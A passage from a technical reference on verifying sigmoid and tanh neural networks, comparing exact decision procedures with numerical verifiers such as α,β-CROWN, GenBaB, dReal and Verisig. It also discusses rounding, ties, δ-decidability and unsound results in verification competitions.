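| "There exist x₁, …, xₙ", with one exponential of one fixed polynomial | (2dH)^((sd)^(O(n))) | *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* |
| Formulas from stochastic games, with a fixed power of e only as a constant | Exponential time | Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti |
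| "There exist", with conditions that a variable is a whole-number power of e | Triply exponential time | Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti |
| Sentences with e^x for the outermost variable, and any quantifiers on the others | None known | Achatz and colleagues |

The first bound applies to mixed queries on one-input networks, and the second to mixed queries on single neurons with several inputs. Both require that the biases leave no constant power of e. For the question of whether σ(x) can be at least x, we have s = 1, d = 2 and H = 1. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the first bound would be 4⁶⁴ ≈ 3·10³⁸ operations, although the question can be settled by hand with one derivative and a few evaluations.

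Most of this bound comes from finding signs at algebraic numbers. Not counting these sign tests, the algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in s, d and the length of the formula, with (sd)¹³ as the main factor. The sign tests take many steps in the worst case because a value can be extremely close to zero without being zero. The bound also assumes that the program stores every coefficient, including the zeros, so it is no smaller for sparse polynomials.

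The exponential-time result is the most relevant one for unmixed queries. Its proof uses the method of "One hidden layer with several inputs", with repeated squaring for large exponents. The result therefore extends to unmixed queries about networks with one hidden layer and rational weights, biases and bounds, provided the output condition has no quantifiers of its own. Such a query takes at most exponential time in the number of digits needed to write it down. This extension is an elementary derivation, not a published theorem.

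The triply exponential bound covers queries in which some inputs must be whole numbers, such as counts. An input x is a whole number exactly when e^x is a whole-number power of e, which the formula can express directly. On a bounded region, we can instead try each whole number, so the theorem is needed only when the region is unbounded. This application is also an elementary observation.

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti report that no complexity bound is known for the procedure of Achatz and colleagues. A related method by Xu, Li and Yang (*Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas*, 2015) can return a quantifier-free formula rather than just a yes or no. *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* reports that the complexity of this method had not been analysed either as of 2019. Both methods isolate roots by repeated halving, and it seems to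 be difficult to estimate how much computation this takes.

### Measured run times

The running time of exact root isolation varies widely on related problems. *Isolating Bounded and Unbounded Real Roots of a Mixed Trigonometric-Polynomial* (2023) reports times for functions that combine polynomials with sines and cosines. Many of its test functions took less than a second, but one took more than eight minutes.

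For ordinary polynomials, *logcf* (2012) describes a program that was two or three times faster than Mathematica 8 on almost all its test problems, most of which had large degrees. It also reports that Sleeve, a program with less careful numerical methods, found only eight real roots for a test polynomial of degree 30 whose roots are all real.

None of these timings is for a neural network, so the counts above allow only a rough estimate of the feasible size for networks with one input. Ten neurons with arbitrary weights, or a total degree of a few thousand, produce lists of about a million numbers, which a computer can easily store. Twenty neurons with 32-bit weights are probably too large for both the dense and the sparse method, unless the weights have special structure. Biases make each of these numbers a polynomial in t, which lowers the feasible size further.

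### Rounding the weights

Rounding the weights to small denominators reduces the degree, and the earlier bound on the effect of changing a bias extends to weights. If we change the weights w_ij by Δw_ij and the biases b_i by Δb_i, the output of a network with one hidden layer changes by at most

¼·Σ_i |v_i|·(Σ_j |Δw_ij|·r_j + |Δb_i|),

where v_i is the output weight of neuron i and r_j is the largest absolute value of input j. This bound is elementary.

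For example, rounding 1.253, −0.517 and 2.041 to the nearest quarter gives 1.25, −0.5 and 2, changes of 0.003, 0.017 and 0.041. This reduces the degree from 3811 to 15. If the output weights are 1 or −1 and x lies between −1 and 1, the output changes by at most 0.061/4 ≈ 0.0153.

Suppose rounding changes the network's output by at most ε. The original network cannot exceed τ if the rounded one cannot exceed τ − ε, and it can exceed τ if the rounded one can exceed τ + ε. We check both conditions exactly, and if neither holds, we need a larger D.

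Each additional binary digit halves the bound on the error but doubles the degree. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and eight neurons with output weights of 1 or −1. Rounding all its hidden weights and biases to multiples of 1/D changes the output by at most 3/D. If the hidden weights have an average absolute value of 1, the degree is about 16D. With D = 256, the error is at most 0.012 and the degree is about 4100. Rounding errors often partly cancel, so the actual error is usually smaller.

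Without the margin ε, rounding can give the wrong answer. The largest output of σ(1.253x) − σ(0.517x) is about 0.1880. Rounding the weights to 1.25 and 0.5 raises it to about 0.1938, so the rounded network exceeds 0.19 although the original does not.

As with biases, we can choose the rounding so that it only ever raises the output. For a positive threshold, only positive x matter here, because the output is negative for negative x. On positive inputs, raising the first weight raises the output. If we keep 0.517 and replace 1.253 with 0.517·17/7 ≈ 1.2556, the weights have the ratio 17 to 7. Rescaling the input turns the network into σ(17s) − σ(7s), and the condition for exceeding 0.19 becomes

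−19 − 119X⁷ + 81X¹⁷ − 19X²⁴ > 0.

The degree is now 24 instead of 1770. The new network has a maximum of about 0.1884, and its output is at least as large as the original's for every positive x, so the original never exceeds 0.19.

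## What numerical verifiers reach, and what their answers mean

For a one-input network with arbitrary weights, exact computation becomes impractical somewhere between ten and twenty neurons. Numerical verifiers can handle hundreds of neurons in several layers because they compute bounds that contain every possible output, rather than the network's exact maximum. They tighten these bounds until the bounds settle the query or time runs out.

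A small network from earlier shows how this works:

g(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(2x), with x between −1 and 0.

The largest output of g is exactly 1/2, at x = 0. The query "Can g exceed 1/2?" is therefore a tie, while "Can g exceed 0.501?" has a slack of 0.001.

### Straight lines around each neuron

The most successful tools enclose each activation between two straight lines. For negative z, σ curves upwards, so any chord lies above the curve and any tangent below it. For positive z, these positions are reversed. If a neuron's input range contains 0, the tool has to choose the lines more carefully or split the range.

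On the whole interval, the chord gives 2σ(x) ≤ 1 + 0.4621x, and the tangent at the midpoint gives σ(2x) ≥ 0.4656 + 0.3932x. Subtracting one from the other shows that

g(x) ≤ 0.5344 + 0.0689x.

So g is at most 0.5344, which settles neither query. The verifier then splits the interval and repeats the calculation on each piece, a strategy called branch-and-bound.

| Piece | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|
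| −1 to 0 | 0.5344 |
| −1 to −1/2 | 0.4981 |
| −1/2 to 0 | 0.5050 |
| −1/2 to −1/4 | 0.5004 |
| −1/4 to 0 | 0.5006 |

Three of these pieces cover the interval with bounds below 0.501, so g never exceeds 0.501.

With more layers, the verifier works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs remain. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so the final bound takes almost no computation.

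The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method. It won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025 and 2026 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Until recently, α,β-CROWN could split the ranges of ReLU neurons but not those of sigmoid neurons. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) added sigmoid splitting with a method called GenBaB. A ReLU has only one sensible splitting point, 0. For other activations, GenBaB computes in advance the points that leave the least area between the upper and lower lines, which takes about 50 seconds for a sigmoid or tanh network. During verification, it estimates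 how much each split would improve the final bound and chooses the best. It stops when the bounds prove the property on every piece or when it reaches the time limit.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers, asking whether a small change to every pixel could alter the classification. For a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, GenBaB proved that 83 of 100 images of handwritten digits were safe from such changes. An attack program, which searches for harmful changes, showed that at most 99 could be safe. For a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB proved 65 images safe, and at most 94 could be.

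Colour photographs were harder to verify. The researchers removed the images that a simple bound could settle and those where the attack succeeded, then kept 100 for each network. With a limit of 300 seconds per image, GenBaB proved 58 of the 100 for a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, compared with 28 without splitting. With 500 neurons per layer, it proved only 24.

### Interval solvers and δ

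dReal, iSAT3 and ksmt are general solvers for formulas with functions such as e^x. They can take a query almost as we wrote it for the exact procedures, with one equation per neuron.

dReal and iSAT3 keep an interval for every variable and use the equations to shrink these intervals. If z is between −0.5 and 0, for example, then h = σ(z) must be between 0.3775 and 0.5. The same equation also works in reverse, so a limit on h restricts z. When no equation shrinks anything further, the solver splits an interval. ksmt instead looks for a solution of the linear constraints, checks it against the nonlinear ones, and adds a new linear constraint to exclude it if it fails.

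dReal stops with "unsat" when it has excluded every possibility. Otherwise it stops with "δ-sat" when it finds a small box on which every constraint holds up to a chosen tolerance δ. iSAT3 can similarly end with a candidate solution that it has not proved to be a real one.

Plain intervals give weaker bounds than lines. If a neuron's pre-activation has a range of width w, its output can vary by up to w/4. On a range that does not contain 0, the best pair of parallel lines are at most about w²/83 apart. Near x = −0.2, where g is about 0.001 below 1/2, plain intervals have to be about 0.002 wide to show that g is below 1/2. Lines show this for the whole interval from −0.38 to −0.2 without splitting it.

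A δ-sat answer can allow more error in the output than δ itself. Suppose the formula for a network with one hidden layer has one equation per neuron and a condition that the output is at least τ. Relaxing each equation by δ can change each h_i by δ, and relaxing the output condition adds another δ. A δ-sat answer then guarantees only an input whose true output is at least

τ − (1 + |v₁| + … + |v_N|)·δ,

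where the v_i are the output weights. For g this is τ − 4δ. With δ = 0.001 and τ = 1/2, the solver could return any x between about −0.32 and 0. This bound is elementary and does not come from a published source. It assumes that the input bounds stay exact. If the solver relaxes them too, it may return an input slightly outside the permitted region.

### Neurons as differential equations

*Verisig* turns each neuron into a small physical process. The function s(t) = σ(t·z) starts at 1/2 when t = 0, reaches σ(z) when t = 1, and satisfies

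s′ = z·s·(1 − s).

Solving this equation over one unit of time therefore gives the neuron's output. A layer becomes a system of these equations running in parallel, and the layers run one after another. Programs for verifying physical systems can then treat the network and the machine it controls as a single system.

One such program, Flow*, encloses all the possible paths at once in a polynomial with an error interval around it. It carries these enclosures through the layers and control steps in order, so a fixed number of steps requires no open-ended search. The system is safe if the enclosures stay within the safe region. If they extend outside it, they may be too wide, and the user can try again with a smaller set of starting states.

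In the 2018 case study of the car on a hill, the controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The developers divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and verified 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The method failed on the last interval because the car could miss the required score of 90. In a simulation starting from the far end, it scored 88.

Verifying a quadrotor controller with two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons took 11 to 59 minutes for each of 16 starting regions. In a separate test without a physical system, on networks with up to ten layers and up to 128 neurons per layer, the running time grew in proportion to the number of layers. An alternative that replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces was faster for small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. The developers also tried dReach, which gives δ-guarantees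 for such systems, but it did not scale as well as Flow*.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the differential equations with Taylor polynomials that have guaranteed error bounds. They report that this made the method about ten times as scalable without losing precision.

The example shows why polynomials help. Around 0, σ(z) is 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48, with an error of at most |z|⁵/480. In g the linear terms cancel, leaving

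g(x) = 1/2 + x³/8, with an error of at most 0.071·|x|⁵.

If the verifier uses one error interval for the whole piece from −1/4 to 0, the upper bound is about 0.50007, compared with 0.5006 from the lines.

### Sizes side by side

The table lists these results beside the network sizes that exact procedures can probably handle. The last three rows give the results of α,β-CROWN. They do not describe pure sigmoid networks, because in the 2026 competition's overview of its benchmarks, sigmoids appear only in networks that also contain ReLUs.

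| Method | Network | Inputs | Settled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | One hidden layer, about ten neurons with arbitrary weights | 1 | Every unmixed query, including ties | Estimate, no published timings |
| Exact | One hidden layer, two neurons | 2 | The unmixed queries worked out by hand earlier | Worked examples |
| Differential equations | Two hidden layers of 16 sigmoids, steering a car | 2 | 12 of 13 starting intervals | *Verisig* |
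| GenBaB | Six layers of 200 sigmoids | 784 | 83 of 100 images | Shi and colleagues |
| GenBaB | Six layers of 100 tanh neurons | 784 | 65 of 100 images | Shi and colleagues |
| GenBaB | Four layers of 500 sigmoids | 3072 | 24 of 100 hard images | Shi and colleagues |
| Lines with branch-and-bound | Digit classifier joined to an image generator, at least 342,000 parameters | 792 | 72 of 72 queries | Ladner and colleagues |
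| Lines with branch-and-bound | Power-grid model that also contains sines and cosines, up to 680,000 parameters | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 queries | Ladner and colleagues |
| Lines with branch-and-bound | Database and video-streaming models, up to 37 million parameters | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 queries | Ladner and colleagues |

Most of the features that put a query beyond the exact procedures do not matter for numerical verifiers. A second hidden layer adds one more round of substitution, and biases and denominators make almost no difference. Numerical verifiers can also compare the output with the input. In one competition benchmark, an added skip connection lets them check whether a controller's output stays close to a linear function of its inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's queries, though the networks used ReLU rather than sigmoid or tanh.

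However, the input regions are usually small. The digit classifiers in the table were tested on tiny changes to one image at a time. An exact procedure, by contrast, can cover a large or even unbounded region without splitting it.

### Slack and ties

If the maximum differs from the threshold, a verifier eventually settles the query by using smaller pieces. For example, it can prove without assuming Schanuel's conjecture that the classifier σ(3σ(x)) with x ≤ 1 never reaches 0.9, because the largest output is about 0.0004 below that threshold.

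The tie in g is different. After k halvings, the piece next to 0 has width 2^(−k), and its upper bound is still above 1/2 by about 8^(−k)/24. Choosing other lines would not help. On a piece from −w to 0, the bound can equal 1/2 at x = 0 only if the lower line for σ(2x) passes through 1/2 there. The best such line is the tangent 1/2 + x/2. At the other end of the piece the bound is then

1/2 + w/2 − tanh(w/2),

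which is larger than 1/2 because tanh(w/2) is smaller than w/2. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately by lines can therefore never prove that g stays at or below 1/2. It runs until its time limit and returns "unknown". dReal would return δ-sat. The exact method proves the claim by factoring the numerator as (X − 1)³. This calculation for lines is elementary and does not come from a published source.

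The related query "Can g reach 1/2?" is easier. The answer is yes, and a verifier that happens to test x = 0 proves it, because σ(0) is exactly 1/2 in floating-point arithmetic. This no longer works if g is shifted right by 1/3, because the network then touches 1/2 at x = 1/3, which has no exact binary representation.

An "unknown" is rarely evidence of a tie, since exact ties are unlikely in trained networks with hundreds of inputs. For the sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons, GenBaB left at least 16 images undecided that the attack could not refute either. It is more likely that the bounds were too loose and there were too many neurons to split within the time limit.

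### What the theory guarantees

A problem is δ-decidable if, for every positive rational δ, an algorithm always stops with one of two answers: the formula has no solution, or it has a solution after we relax every constraint by δ. When both are true, the algorithm may give either. *Verisig* points out that queries about sigmoid networks are δ-decidable at any depth, because programs can compute σ as precisely as required.

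Under quasi-decidability, any answer the algorithm gives to the original question must be correct, but the algorithm may run forever on a tie. It must stop whenever sufficiently small changes to the formula would leave the answer the same.

A δ-complete solver can be turned into a quasi-decision procedure. Take the query whether a network with one hidden layer can reach τ on a bounded box, and let c = 1 + |v₁| + … + |v_N|. For δ = 1/10, 1/100 and so on, we run the solver twice:

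1. We ask whether the output can reach τ. If the solver returns "unsat", the answer is no.
2. We ask whether it can reach τ + 2cδ. If the solver returns "δ-sat", some input has a true output of at least τ + cδ, so the answer is yes.

If the maximum is below τ, the relaxed version of the first question has no solution once δ is small enough, so the solver has to return "unsat". If the maximum is above τ, it exceeds τ + 2cδ once δ is small enough, so the solver has to return "δ-sat" on the second question. The loop runs forever only if the maximum is exactly τ. This argument is elementary and does not come from a published source. It also works for deeper networks, with a larger c.

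For this kind of query, the advantage of an exact procedure is therefore limited to ties and to the guarantee that the computation stops.

### Wrong answers

These guarantees assume that the program is correct and accounts for its own rounding errors. On the tie in g, the excess over 1/2 falls to about 1.5·10⁻¹⁶ after 16 halvings, which is the size of a rounding error in double precision. A verifier that ignores rounding might then report a proof that g never exceeds 1/2. This is true of g, but the verifier could report the same for a network that exceeds 1/2 by a tiny amount.

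Tools that account for floating-point error round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which finished third in both competitions, is one tool whose developers claim floating-point soundness. In the 2026 report they limit this claim to computations on a CPU, and their entry that year ran on a machine with a GPU. Their 2025 claim that PyRAT always reaches an answer given enough time covers only ReLU networks.

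Published results contain errors too. An earlier paper reported that the tool Marabou had verified 96 of 100 images for a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues noticed that, given the attack program's results, at most 92 images could be safe. If the two experiments used the same settings, at least four of the proofs were wrong.

The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools lost points for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Agate had 955 such cases, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. Five tools had none, including the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with an AI coding assistant.

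α,β-CROWN lost its points on SoundnessBench, a set of 60 queries, some with counterexamples that the designers hid from the usual search methods. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results on the same set. Without such test cases, a wrong proof can easily go unnoticed. On a benchmark of image classifiers based on transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 queries as proved, while the next best tool managed 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. But the designers had already removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

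A verifier can score well without proving its answers. SobolBox tests many inputs and returns "no" if it finds no violation near the largest and smallest outputs. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but all 59 of them on the benchmark with the skip connection counted as correct.

The two competition benchmarks designed to test correctness contain only ReLU networks. One of them, SAT ReLU, already includes ties. It encodes logical puzzles so that one output is zero when every input is zero or one and positive otherwise. The query requires this output to be at most zero, so any solution meets the condition with no slack. The tie in g could be a similar test for sigmoid networks. A verifier would be wrong to report that g cannot reach 1/2 on the interval from −1 to 0, or that it can exceed 1/2 there, at least for real numbers.

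### The network on paper and the running program

The last qualification is necessary because a computer that runs the network does not compute g exactly. Let x = −2⁻⁵², and suppose a program computes σ(z) as 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in double precision, rounding each result to the nearest available number:

- For the first neuron, e^(−x) rounds to 1 + 2⁻⁵². Adding 1 gives a number halfway between two available ones, which rounds to 2, so σ(x) becomes 1/2.
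- For the second neuron, e^(−2x) rounds to 1 + 2⁻⁵¹. Adding 1 is now exact, and the division gives σ(2x) = 1/2 − 2⁻⁵³.

The program outputs 2·(1/2) − (1/2 − 2⁻⁵³) = 1/2 + 2⁻⁵³, which exceeds 1/2, even though we have an exact proof that g never does. The proof is correct, but the program computes a different function from g. This calculation is elementary and not from a published source.

The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks. If the output meets the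 query's condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that claim a proof.

This rule makes the results reproducible, but they still depend on the chosen program. If ONNX Runtime rounded g as just described, the input −2⁻⁵² would count as a fully valid counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the property over the real numbers would lose 150 points.

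An exact answer applies to the running program if the margin is larger than the rounding errors. The first example network in this reference stays below the threshold 1.4621171573 by about 4·10⁻¹¹. Double-precision errors in such a small network are far smaller, so a double-precision program also stays below the threshold. Single-precision numbers near 1.46 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the exact answer does not settle whether a single-precision program stays below it.

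### Choosing a method

A numerical verifier is a sensible first step even for a small network. If it finds a counterexample, we can evaluate the network at that input with interval arithmetic, which proves the counterexample is real if the whole output interval lies beyond the threshold. If it finds none, we can repeat the query with a slightly stricter threshold to see how much slack there is. For the result to serve as a certificate, the verifier should also round its bounds outwards, or a second tool should confirm the result.

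If the answer is "unknown" or δ-sat, the next step is to move the threshold by the smallest amount that matters in practice. For g, the query takes three pieces when the limit is 0.501 instead of 0.5. Engineers can usually accept a change this small.

An exact procedure is worth the effort when the threshold cannot be changed, as in a mathematical proof or a test case for verifiers. The query should then be one that the table in "Writing the query as a formula and checking which procedure covers it" marks as unconditional, and the network should be small enough for the computation to be feasible under the estimates in "How fast the exact computation grows".

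For a query that the table marks as conditional, we can look for a symmetry or a cancellation that proves a tie directly.
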